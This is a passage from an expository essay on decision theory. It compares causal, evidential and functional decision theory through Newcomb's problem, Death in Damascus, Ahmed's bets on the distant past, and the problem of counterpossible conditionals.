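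If you are the simulation and take one box, you cause the box to be full. The real person then gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, an average of $1,000,010. If you are the simulation and take both boxes, you cause the box to be empty, and the real person gets nothing with probability 0.99 and $1,000 with probability 0.01. If you are the real person, the usual causal calculation applies, with a 99% chance that the box is full.

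One-boxing is better by $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and worse by $1,000 if you are real. These differences don't depend on the initial 99%. One-boxing therefore has the higher causal expected utility whenever the probability that you are the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

But the argument works only if the simulated person cares about the real person's money. Carlsmith imagines instead that each version cares only about himself, and that the predictor will shut the simulation down as soon as the simulated person has chosen, so he gets nothing either way. If you start out 99% confident that both versions will take both boxes, one-boxing is worth half of $10,000, or $5,000, and two-boxing is worth half of $11,000, or $5,500. So you should take both boxes, and the same holds for any probability of being the simulation short of certainty.

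Carlsmith has three further objections. First, each player in the twin's dilemma cares only about her own money, so being unsure which twin you are gives you no causal reason to cooperate. You might even know which twin you are, because your hat is blue and your twin's is red. Second, a predictor may not need to simulate you in a way that leaves you unsure whether you are the simulation. A predictor who proves a theorem about your program doesn't create anyone who could face the boxes. Third, Carlsmith doesn't think this uncertainty explains why one-boxing attracts him. The calculation is correct for people who care about the real player, but it replaces the argument from shared computation with an ordinary causal argument that works in far fewer cases.

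Wolfgang Spohn takes a different causal route in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012). The causes of an agent's act include the beliefs, desires and intentions from which she decides, which Spohn calls her decision situation. He lets her use a "reflexive" model that includes this situation among the causes and effects she considers. Her act comes too late to influence the prediction, but her decision situation may influence both the prediction and the act. If she asks which decision situation would have the best effects, she will count the full box among the effects of being set to take one box, and so she will take one box.

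The difficulty is that a predictor who examined you yesterday examined a state that already existed then. A more orthodox causal theorist will say that today's deliberation can't cause that state, so you can't choose it. Spohn's argument is more persuasive if the predictor watches you while you are still deciding.

### Whether causal theorists imagine the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares think that causal theorists choose badly because they imagine the wrong alternatives. Their example is Carl, who follows CDT and has just come away from a perfect predictor with only $1,000. Carl would say that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing. In the situation he describes, a predictor who never errs makes a mistake exactly when Carl changes his choice. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336.

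For the same reason, they don't think dominance gives independent support for two-boxing. Two-boxing dominates if you hold the prediction fixed while you vary the act, but one-boxing is better if you let the prediction vary with the decision. Each method of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't show which method is right.

Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they consider what would happen if you took one box, he says, they consider a situation in which your decision function outputs one-boxing. They don't suppose that you take one box even though your decision function outputs two-boxing and you have complete control over your behaviour. He adds that the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options.

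Schwarz is right that the causal theorist need not contradict herself. A predictor who is never wrong could still have been wrong, just as a player who wins every match could have lost one. Likewise, you might have defected while your copy cooperated, if something had gone differently in your room alone. But part of the charge still holds, because she gives weight to situations she is certain are not actual. She thinks she has to do this to find out what an act would achieve.

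### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper illustrated this disagreement with an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, but Death knew all along that he would be there and finds him the next day. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death perfectly predicts which city the man will be in, writes it in an appointment book, and goes there. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to the man, and fleeing costs him $1,000.

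Evidential and functional decision theorists both say he should stay. Death will be wherever he goes, so he may as well save the $1,000. For a causal theorist the advice keeps changing. Let *p* be the man's credence that Death will be in Damascus:

Staying: $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*)

Fleeing: $1,000,000 × *p* − $1,000

Staying is better if *p* is below 0.5005, and fleeing is better if *p* is above that. If the man expects to stay, he is nearly certain that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. But if he then plans to flee, he becomes nearly certain that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

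Joyce answers in a 2012 paper that the man should keep revising his credences until they stop changing. They stop when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, because both options are then worth $499,500 by the causal formula, and he may choose either. Yudkowsky and Soares object that he has almost an even chance of wasting $1,000, and that he is choosing as if he had about a 50% chance of survival when he knows he has none.

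Yudkowsky and Soares strengthen the objection by adding a coin whose tosses are truly random, so that even Death can't predict them. For $1, the man can let the coin choose his city, which gives him a real 50% chance of survival. Using the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, before he pays for it. But the causal formula assigns the same value to choosing without the coin, so he declines to pay a dollar for an even chance of saving his life. They call this "wildly irrational".

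Causal theorists have not generally accepted this verdict. Gibbard and Harper treat the instability as a feature of the man's predicament, in which any reason to think he will go to one city is a reason to go to the other. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would deny that their theory goes wrong in Dicing with Death, Ahmed's version of the coin case. Kocurek, also a causal theorist, rejects the claim that examples like Death in Damascus show something wrong with CDT in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. A causal theorist could defend refusing the coin by pointing out that Death's book already names a city. If that city is Damascus, riding to Aleppo would certainly save the man, while tossing the coin would save him only half the time. On this view, since he has no idea which city the book names, the coin is no better than simply picking one.

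This defence is consistent, but it is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can say that she took the best option she had, but the man who refuses the coin can't. By causal standards, one of the two cities would have saved his life, and he went to the other, as he had known he would.

### Betting on the past

A causal theorist might dismiss these examples as fantasies, since they all involve a predictor or a copy. But if determinism is true, the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together imply everything you will do. You can't affect either, yet together they are bound to match your choice as perfectly as any copy would.

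Determinism also creates a problem for Pruss's friend Fred. If Fred knows the whole past and all the laws, he can work out what you will choose. Suppose they imply that you will take both boxes. Then one-boxing is inconsistent with what Fred knows (K), so E[V | one-boxing and K] has no obvious value. A causal theorist has to suppose that something Fred knows is false in order to evaluate one-boxing.

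The usual answer comes from Lewis's theory of conditionals, on which we suppose that the past was the same until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle", such as one extra neuron firing, broke the actual laws. This normally causes no problem, because nothing you care about depends on the miracle. Ahmed designed a bet whose payoff does depend on it.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. Suzie is certain that determinism is true but still believes that she is free.

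| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: Suzie raises her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2: Suzie lowers her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie has no influence over the distant past, so a causal theorist uses the same probability *c* for P for both bets. Bet 1 is worth 10*c* − (1 − *c*) = 11*c* − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth *c* − 10(1 − *c*) = 11*c* − 10 dollars. The causal theorist therefore recommends Bet 1, which is $9 better whatever the value of *c*. But P is false if Suzie takes Bet 1 and true if she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose a dollar on Bet 1 and certain to win a dollar on Bet 2.

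Ahmed also shows that, for Suzie, raising her hand amounts to betting against the laws of nature. Bet 1 pays $10 only if the past determined that she would lower her hand and she raises it anyway. That would take a miracle, and Suzie is certain that there won't be one.

A causal theorist might object that two of the four cells are impossible and don't belong in the table. Without them, Suzie chooses between losing a dollar and winning one. Ahmed answers that CDT requires all four, because it evaluates an act she won't perform while holding the actual past fixed. A causal theorist might instead extend the notion of causation so that Suzie's act does affect the past. But then, if determinism is true, everything anyone does has effects millions of years ago, and Ahmed doubts that this is still a theory of causation.

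Others might reject determinism, or deny that Suzie is free if it is true. Neither reply removes the problem, because probabilistic laws can support a similar bet. Suppose the laws make a claim Q about the distant past 80% likely to be true if Suzie lowers her hand, and only 20% likely if she raises it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT favours raising her hand, because that pays $2 more whether or not Q is true. But on average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents, and people who lower them gain 20 cents.

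The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so a committed two-boxer could accept Bet 1 too. But Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, and the causal theorists among them insisted that CDT doesn't really recommend Bet 1. This agreement makes the bet a better test than Newcomb's problem, where many thoughtful people accept the causal verdict. The difficulty also doesn't depend on shared computation, since nothing ran a model of Suzie in 10 million BC. The ancient past matches her choice only because it led to that choice.

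### One way of supposing, two bets

A causal theorist could perhaps take the sensible side of Ahmed's bets and still take both boxes if she found a better way of supposing that she acts differently. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that there is no such way. He considers two claims that causal theorists are under pressure to accept. The first is that someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and who is confident of a deterministic theory, must answer "yes" when asked whether the theory is true. The second is that she must take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's.

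*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) restates Elga's proof with two bets. Let D be a deterministic theory in which you are highly confident. In the first problem, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and lowering it wins the same prize if D is false. It seems you should raise your hand. For the second problem, let H be the proposition that the distant past was in a state that, together with D, implies that you now raise your hand. Raising your hand gets you $1,000,000 if H is true and nothing otherwise. Lowering it gets you $1,000 more in either case. This is Newcomb's problem with the past as the predictor, and a causal theorist lowers her hand.

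The proof compares how probable H is on the supposition of each act.

1. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true too. So on the supposition that you raise your hand, H is at least as probable as D.
2. If you lower your hand and D is true, H must be false. So on the supposition that you lower your hand, H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
3. Raising your hand is the better choice in the first problem only if D is more probable on the supposition that you raise it than the falsity of D is on the supposition that you lower it.
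4. It follows that H is more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand. If the million is large enough compared with the thousand, raising your hand is then the better choice in the second problem as well.

For example, suppose D has a probability of 0.9 on either supposition. Then H has a probability of at least 0.9 if you raise your hand and at most 0.1 if you lower it. In the second problem, raising your hand is worth at least $900,000, and lowering it is worth at most $101,000.

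The proof doesn't depend on a particular account of what it is to suppose an act, so it applies to evidential, causal and many other theories. It does assume that contradictory combinations, such as D and H both being true while you lower your hand, have zero probability under every supposition. A causal theorist could reject that assumption, but Schwarz says causal theorists don't do so.

Lewis's small miracles give the causal answer in the second problem but the wrong answer in the first. Suppose D is true and you assert it. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same and a miracle would have made D false, so your denial would have been true. In Kment's version of the case, denying a theory therefore never has a lower causal value than asserting it, however confident you are that the theory is true.

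Some philosophers prefer to hold the laws fixed and suppose that the past was slightly different all the way back. This gives the right answers in Ahmed's bet and in the case where you say whether D is true. But Kment describes another bet, with the same payoffs as Suzie's, on whether the laws together with yesterday's actual state determine that you won't raise your arm. If you hold the laws fixed, you have to treat that proposition as unaffected by your act, and you will again choose the bet you are certain to lose.

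### Replies to Ahmed and Elga

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, want to keep both CDT and the idea that people can make real choices in a deterministic world. They count only the conditionals that are relevant to deliberation, so they can leave out a small miracle that would win Suzie's bet. Their proposal keeps most of CDT, but they need a reason for leaving out Suzie's miracle while keeping the predictor's mistake in Newcomb's problem.

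Fusco's reply questions the assumption in Elga's proof that the same kind of supposition can be applied to a single set of credences in both problems. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor of what you will do. As you come to favour an act, you also become more confident that the laws predict it, by ordinary learning from evidence. Skyrms had built a version of CDT in which an agent's credences shift this way as she deliberates, much as the man in Damascus keeps revising his. Deliberation leads you towards different acts in the two problems, so you needn't have the same credences in both by the time you choose. Fusco argues that a causal theorist can therefore bet on D in the first problem and take both boxes in the second.

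This avoids the contradiction, but Elga's result still holds for any one set of credences, so no single set can support both choices. Fusco's causal theorist therefore has to accept that what she should believe about the laws and the past when she acts depends partly on which bet she has been considering.

Kment revises CDT. He thinks you should judge an act by how likely a good outcome is in situations where you perform it and everything your decision doesn't affect is as it actually is, assuming that such situations are possible. If the unaffected facts determine what you do, they allow only the act you actually perform, so assuming that they allow the act you are judging works like learning that you perform it. On his view, you should then follow EDT, but you should follow CDT if the unaffected facts leave your act open. If you are unsure, you should average the values EDT and CDT give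 the act, weighted by how confident you are that those facts determine what you do.

Suzie is certain of determinism, so by Kment's theory she should take Bet 2. The theory agrees with orthodox CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem but not in others, and the difference may be larger than it first appears. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the past determines the agent's act, and let *w* be the weight on the evidential value. One-boxing is $979,000 better by EDT and $1,000 worse by CDT, so it is better overall when *w* is above about 0.001. On these figures, the theory supports taking both boxes only for someone who is almost certain that the past leaves her choice open.

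Kment's rule would also favour cooperating in Carlsmith's version of the twin's dilemma, where your program and its input determine which button you press. It would do so because facts you can't affect have already fixed your act, which makes the act evidence about everything else those facts imply, including the copy's choice. That choice would matter just as much if the copy reached it by some other calculation.

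## How functional decision theory turns shared computation into a rule

Kment's rule gives weight to a copy's choice even if the copy reached it by a different calculation. By contrast, an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) takes account of whatever depends on the output of her decision function and ignores every other correlation between her act and the world. She therefore treats Newcomb's predictor and the smoking lesion differently.

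### From timeless to functional decision theory

The idea of giving an abstract calculation its own node in a causal graph goes back to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Without that node, the graph wrongly makes the results of two calculators doing the same calculation independent. In Yudkowsky's example, one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. You know that both work and that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but not which. If the results were independent, there would be a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. Someone who believed this would pay ten cents for a bet that pays $100 if that happens, and would lose the ten cents because two working calculators will show the same answer.

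Yudkowsky had the agent represent her own decision in the graph too, as the output of an abstract computation that may also run elsewhere. Such an agent takes one box and cooperates with her twin, but still ignores a gene that is merely correlated with her act.

Yudkowsky and Soares recast the idea as functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of the "updateless" theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. They presented their paper at a philosophy workshop in 2017 and published a revised version in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

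Their case for the theory includes a new variant of Death in Damascus. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods, which leaves him $500 ahead after the cost of the climb. If he survives, he ends up $1 behind overall. Wherever Death has written in his book that he will go, the man would do better in either city than on the mountain, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so the man will get $500 if he climbs and nothing if he doesn't, and under FDT he should climb.

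### What depends on a decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. "Subjunctive" refers to conditionals about what would be true if something else were true. Here, if the function had a different value, both systems would behave differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it shows. She would write something else if it showed something else, so her note causally depends on the calculator's output. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so an agent who follows FDT still cares about the ordinary effects of her actions. The matching colours of the two pink calculators involve neither kind of dependence.

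Neither the scribe nor a predictor who proves a theorem about your program computes the function. So the relation has to include anything that would differ if the function's value were different, such as the contents of Newcomb's closed box.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how FDT differs from CDT with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "cooperate" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if one token, her own act here and now, were different. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if the type were different, so that every correct computation of her function on this input ended in the other act. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview with Soares, says that she picks the output with the best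 effects "across all instances of that algorithm". "Best" here means best by her own preferences, and she values her twin's cooperation only for the money it brings her.

### Changing one variable in a graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized interventions on causal graphs. If you see a barometer's needle drop, you should expect rain, but not if you pushed the needle down yourself. Pearl writes the push as do(needle = low). To calculate its effects, you delete any arrows that lead into the needle, set it to "low" and recompute only what lies downstream, which doesn't include the weather.

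Yudkowsky and Soares use this operation to state both theories. Let P be the agent's credences, G her graph, x her observations and V the value of the outcome to her. E stands for the average of V, weighted by probability. The two rules are:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[V | do(Act = *a*), Observations = x]

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)]

In the CDT formula, the agent sets her physical act, and the arrows in G represent causes. In the FDT formula, G also includes variables for the values of mathematical functions, and she sets the variable for FDT's output given her credences, graph and observations. Her observations therefore help determine which variable she sets, instead of being treated as given. This change in the role of observations makes no difference in the standard Newcomb's problem, because she learns nothing about the closed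 box before she chooses.

The FDT formula requires the agent to refer to the output of the calculation she is carrying out. She can use a variable for that output without knowing its value, just as you can write "678 × 987" without knowing the product, so the formula need not be circular. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

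### Newcomb's problem step by step

Carl, who follows CDT, has a graph with his predisposition at the top. Arrows lead from it to his act and to the prediction. Another arrow leads from the prediction to the closed box, and the box and the act each have an arrow to the payoff. Fiona, who follows FDT, has a graph of the same shape, but the variable at the top is F, the output of her decision function.

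1. She sets F to "one box".
2. She follows the arrow from F to her act, so she takes one box.
3. She follows the arrow from F to the prediction. The predictor is 99% accurate, so the probability that she predicted one-boxing, and filled the box, is 0.99.
4. She works out the payoff, which is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

She then sets F to "two boxes" and repeats the steps. The probability that the box is full is now 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. Carl sets his act instead of the variable at the top. No arrow leads from his act to the box, so the probability that it is full is the same whichever act he sets, and he takes both.

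An evidential decision theorist would get the same two figures as Fiona. But Fiona counts only what depends on F, while an evidentialist would also count anything else the act is evidence about.

By the end of this reasoning, Fiona is almost certain that she will take one box, and so 99% confident that the box is full. That confidence gives her no reason to switch to taking both. To evaluate taking both, she has to set F to "two boxes", and on that supposition the box is probably empty, even though she is confident that it is actually full. She can reason this way without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to expecting that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem were false.

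### Why the same rule recommends smoking

In the smoking lesion, Fiona's graph has no arrow from F to the lesion or to the cancer. Setting F to "smoke" therefore doesn't change her credence that she will get cancer, and she gains the pleasure of smoking.

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ even by causal standards. A causal decision theorist would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that commitment would not prevent the cancer. This difference makes it harder to insist that anyone who smokes must also take two boxes.

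The lesion still has to influence smoking somehow. It can do so only by changing which decision function a person's brain computes, which inputs the function gets, or whether her body carries out the result. As Soares and Levinstein point out, it can't change the function's output for given inputs, because that output is mathematically determined.

Yudkowsky and Soares choose the first two possibilities. People with the lesion love smoking, and people without it slightly dislike it, so the two groups feed different preferences into FDT and in effect run different decision functions. Fiona doesn't know which group she belongs to. Let *p* be her credence that she has the lesion, and suppose that she loves smoking. If she has the lesion, the function she is computing controls her act, and an output of "smoke" brings her $1,000 worth of pleasure. If she doesn't have it, the other function controls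 her act, and this output makes no difference. Smoking is therefore better by $1,000*p*, or $500 if *p* is one half. The chance of cancer is the same for both options, so it cancels out. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is odd for an agent to be unsure what she wants.

### Where the graph comes from

These verdicts depend on which arrows the graph contains. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operation that takes any mathematical claim and works out what else would be true if that claim were. They don't know how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing how a change in a function's value would affect everything else.

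Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT also takes a graph as given. But Pearl has explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. One obstacle is that experimenters learn about causes by changing one thing and watching what follows. They can give a calculator a different sum and see whether another machine's display changes too, but they can't change what a given sum equals.

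A case from the philosopher Andy Egan shows how much the choice of graph matters. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you would much rather live among them than die, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein say FDT can represent this case in several ways. They prefer to treat being a psychopath as a matter of what you would do in various circumstances, which depends on your decision function. The graph then has an arrow from that function to whether you are a psychopath, and under FDT you shouldn't press the button.

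Soares and Levinstein also consider treating psychopathy as a condition that partly controls what people do, as a lesion might. They use this approach for a similar case from James Joyce. You have a tyrant in your sights, and 20% of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot and certain to miss. Your country loses 30 units of value if you miss and gains 10 if you hit. FDT uses the 20% base rate as the probability that you have the lesion, even though shooting is evidence that you have it. Where the theory's output controls your act, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average and holding fire is worth 0, so you should shoot. If you applied the same approach to Egan's button and thought psychopaths were rare enough, you should press it. The FDT formula is the same in both approaches. They choose between the approaches by considering what psychopathy is, which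 is sensible, but they have no general method for choosing.

With an exact copy, it is easy to say which arrows a defender of FDT should draw, but a critic can still ask why anyone should draw them. According to the third step of the argument from shared computation, what the predictor did depends on what you decide. FDT represents this claim as an arrow from F to the prediction, and its formula determines what to do if the arrow belongs there. A causal decision theorist who denies the claim will leave the arrow out.

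### Staying neutral about what computations are

In Yudkowsky's diagrams, an arrow from a mathematical function to a box of money means only that uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a cause. For example, learning the product of 678 and 987 makes the two displays independent, just as learning about a common cause would. Yudkowsky warns against reading the arrow as a claim that abstract objects can act on physical ones, and says he isn't claiming that computations have "Platonic existence".

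Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on the metaphysical status of computations, and say they speak of a logical object only to simplify the exposition. They compare an agent's imagined alternatives to notes on scratch paper, which help her choose but needn't describe any possible world.

Much of this neutrality is reasonable. An engineer can use numbers to design a bridge without deciding whether numbers exist, and a causal decision theorist can have good reason to avoid poison without a finished theory of causation. FDT could likewise give good advice whatever functions turn out to be.

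But the theory can't be neutral about what an agent settles when she decides. Uncertainty about a lesion also behaves like uncertainty about a cause, so this likeness can't explain why Fiona sets the value of her function and not the presence of the lesion. Explaining that requires the control argument's premise that deciding settles the function's value wherever it is computed. This premise is a substantial claim about agency, even though it leaves open whether functions exist.

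The first of Yudkowsky and Soares's two defences is that CDT is no better off. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, yet CDT has her compare several. They argue that any principled objection to controlling the type of an act would therefore also rule out controlling the token. This is a fair reply to people who think determinism excludes all control, but it doesn't answer the objection that a function's value, unlike an act, is not contingent.

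Their other defence, which they call primary, is that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want across a range of problems. Even if true, this supports being disposed to follow FDT more directly than it supports any particular act, so it can't replace a defence of the dependence.

### "If I did A" and "if my function output A"

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. One of his main complaints was that in some passages the agent asks what would happen if she performed an act, while in others she asks what would happen if FDT output that act.

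If the agent is asking what would happen if she performed the act, FDT becomes a version of CDT, because Gibbard, Harper and Joyce evaluate acts in the same way. The two sides would then disagree only about whether you would get a million if you took one box. Schwarz says that if the box is empty and you can't affect its contents, the natural answer in ordinary English is that you would get an empty box. He accepts that, with a very reliable predictor, people may also read the question as letting the past vary with the act. But he sees no argument for preferring that reading, and he doesn't think the winnings of one-boxers could provide one, since they have no bearing on what an English sentence means.

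If Fiona is asking about the function, the output she supposes may never lead to the act. For example, a blackmailer might write only to people she is certain will pay. If Fiona's function outputs "refuse" for the situation in which a letter arrives, no letter arrives and Fiona never refuses anything. FDT counts this in favour of refusing. But if FDT were supposing that Fiona refuses, she would refuse in the supposed case, so it must instead be supposing that her function outputs "refuse".

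Schwarz recommends that FDT's defenders use only the question about the function. They already do this in their formula, which sets F rather than the act, and Soares and Levinstein adopt the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Schwarz's complaint therefore doesn't require a change to the formula, but it makes the theory less intuitive. You have an obvious reason to take one box if doing so would get you a million, but if you would get the million because a function had a certain output, you have a reason to act only if that output is up to you.

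Asking about the function also means considering other people's choices. In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having the child, and he ends up much worse off than a causal decision theorist would in his place.

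Strictly, the formula concerns FDT's output for one person's credences, graph and observations, so the father's choice is relevant only if his inputs were the same as his son's. A defender could dismiss the example on this ground, but no predictor has a perfect record of everything you believe, so if small differences in inputs made the father's choice irrelevant, they would usually make the prediction irrelevant too, and FDT would rarely recommend one-boxing. A defender who wants to count the predictor but not the father would need to explain which differences matter.

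Schwarz also asks why the agent should suppose something mathematically impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents could exist even if she isn't one. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They object that the predictor forecast the output of her actual function, so she would still have to imagine that this function had produced a different output.

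Their objection seems too hasty when the predictor has examined the agent herself. If she had been a different kind of person all along, the predictor would have examined that person and made a different forecast. But suppose two strangers on opposite sides of the universe have independently come to compute the same function. If one of them had been a different kind of agent, the other would have been exactly as he is. Each can connect his choice to the other's only by supposing that the function they share had a different value.

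## Supposing that a calculation had come out differently

On Monday, a predictor copies your program, runs it on an exact description of the choice you will face on Friday, and gets the output "one box". She puts $1,000,000 in the closed box. On Friday, your own run gives the same output, and you take only the closed box. What would the closed box have held if you had taken both boxes?

Suppose you took one box and found the million in it. A causal decision theorist will say that the box would still have held the million if you had taken both. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it would have been empty, because you would have taken both only if your decision function had output "two boxes", and it would then have given the same output when the predictor ran it on Monday. But your function outputs "one box" on this input in every possible world, so the case in which it outputs "two boxes"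 is impossible.

Philosophers call a conditional a counterpossible if its "if" clause could not have been true. An agent who follows FDT relies on at least one counterpossible in every decision, because she compares at least two outputs of a function that has only one. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes decision theories as different ways of building a hypothetical world in which the agent chooses something else. CDT changes as little as possible, EDT changes a great deal, and FDT is somewhere in between. If FDT's hypothetical world is impossible, the agent needs a way to tell what else is true in it.

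### Why the standard theory gives no guidance

Most philosophers analyse "if A were the case, C would be" following Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). Roughly, the conditional is true if C holds in the possible worlds where A holds that are otherwise most like the actual world. "If you had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true because the glass breaks in the worlds where you drop it and little else is different.

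If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true, so C trivially holds in all of them. Every counterpossible, meaning a conditional with an impossible antecedent, is therefore true. If your function had output "two boxes", the closed box would have been empty and you would have received $1,000, but it is also true that the box would have been full and you would have received $1,001,000. Reasoning this way gives you no single figure to compare with the $1,000,000 you get by taking one box.

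Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept that all counterpossibles are true and think that our contrary intuitions mislead us. FDT might still work if they are right, because its defenders don't have to use ordinary English conditionals. They could give the agent another procedure for deciding which outcome to associate with each output, but they would still have to specify it.

### Contradictions, credences and other inputs

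One of Schwarz's three worries about any such procedure comes from proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians accept whatever follows from a supposition, however absurd. For example, to show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. None of those primes divides the result, so there must be another prime, which contradicts the supposition.

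In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the output both is and is not "one box", you can infer from the first half that the output is "one box" or the moon is made of cheese. Since the output is not "one box", the moon must be made of cheese. Your program's text implies that its output is "one box", so supposing that it is "two boxes" produces a contradiction. From that you could conclude that the closed box is empty, that it holds a million or, as Schwarz puts it, that it contains a round square.

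Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still be probabilities after an impossible supposition. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't compare payoffs. But some elementary facts imply that her function doesn't have the output she is supposing. The laws of probability require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties, so she would have to be certain that her supposition is false. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's applies to FDT. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility, but it assumes that credences are still probabilities under a supposition.

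The remaining worry is whether you can suppose that FDT gives a different output for one problem while holding fixed its outputs for others. Philosophers have good accounts of what it is to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, but a function's value has no time or place. If the other outputs can't be held fixed, Schwarz says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

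Both answers have problems, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose that on Monday the predictor mistakenly ran your program on a description in which the open box holds $999 instead of $1,000. If the output for $999 stays fixed when you suppose a different output for $1,000, her prediction stays fixed too, and you should take both boxes. If the output for $999 changes as well, you should take only one, but then you need a rule for whether the outputs for $900, for $100,000, or for an entirely different game also change. FDT's formula has a separate variable for each input, so it holds the other outputs fixed unless someone adds arrows between the variables.

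### Different arithmetic, different physics

MacAskill makes a related point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world with different mathematics would have different physics. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336, either mathematics as a whole is radically different there or every mathematical claim is true. In both cases the physics would be unlike ours, and there might be no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. He thinks the same would happen if you imagined FDT giving a different output.

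If he is right, FDT's advice would be worse than useless, because it would recommend whatever you are going to do. FDT would evaluate your function's actual output in the ordinary world and every other output in a worthless one, so the actual output would look best. It would recommend taking one box if that is what your function outputs, and taking both if your function outputs that instead.

But the objection assumes that anyone who imagines a change in mathematics must also imagine all its consequences, and this is false according to theories of impossible worlds.

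### Which impossible world is nearest

In 1997 Daniel Nolan proposed adding impossible worlds to the standard theory. An impossible world is a way things could not have been, and it need not contain everything that follows from what is true in it. Nolan's best-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who believed that he had squared the circle, a construction that mathematicians later proved impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. The standard theory makes both conditionals true. With impossible worlds, only the first is true, because the children's lives are unchanged in the nearest world where Hobbes succeeds. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago defend and develop this approach in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019).

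This approach answers the worry about contradictions, since a world can have one impossible feature without having every impossible feature. It also lets you imagine a different output while keeping atoms and electrons.

Kocurek uses a similar idea to answer the worry about probabilities. If an agent imagines that A is both true and not true, then "A" and "not A" must each have probability 1, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. But their probabilities are supposed to add up to 1. Kocurek thinks this argument relies on confusing two meanings of "not". In an impossible scenario, "not A" may be true even though "A" is true as well. But a theorist who describes the scenario from outside can still say that "A" either is or is not true in it, and the probabilities of those two options add up to 1. The agent's credences can therefore obey the laws of probability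 as the theorist states them. That may not be enough to defend the claim about Joyce's theorem, because Schwarz objects separately that an agent may never perform the act that she supposes FDT to recommend.

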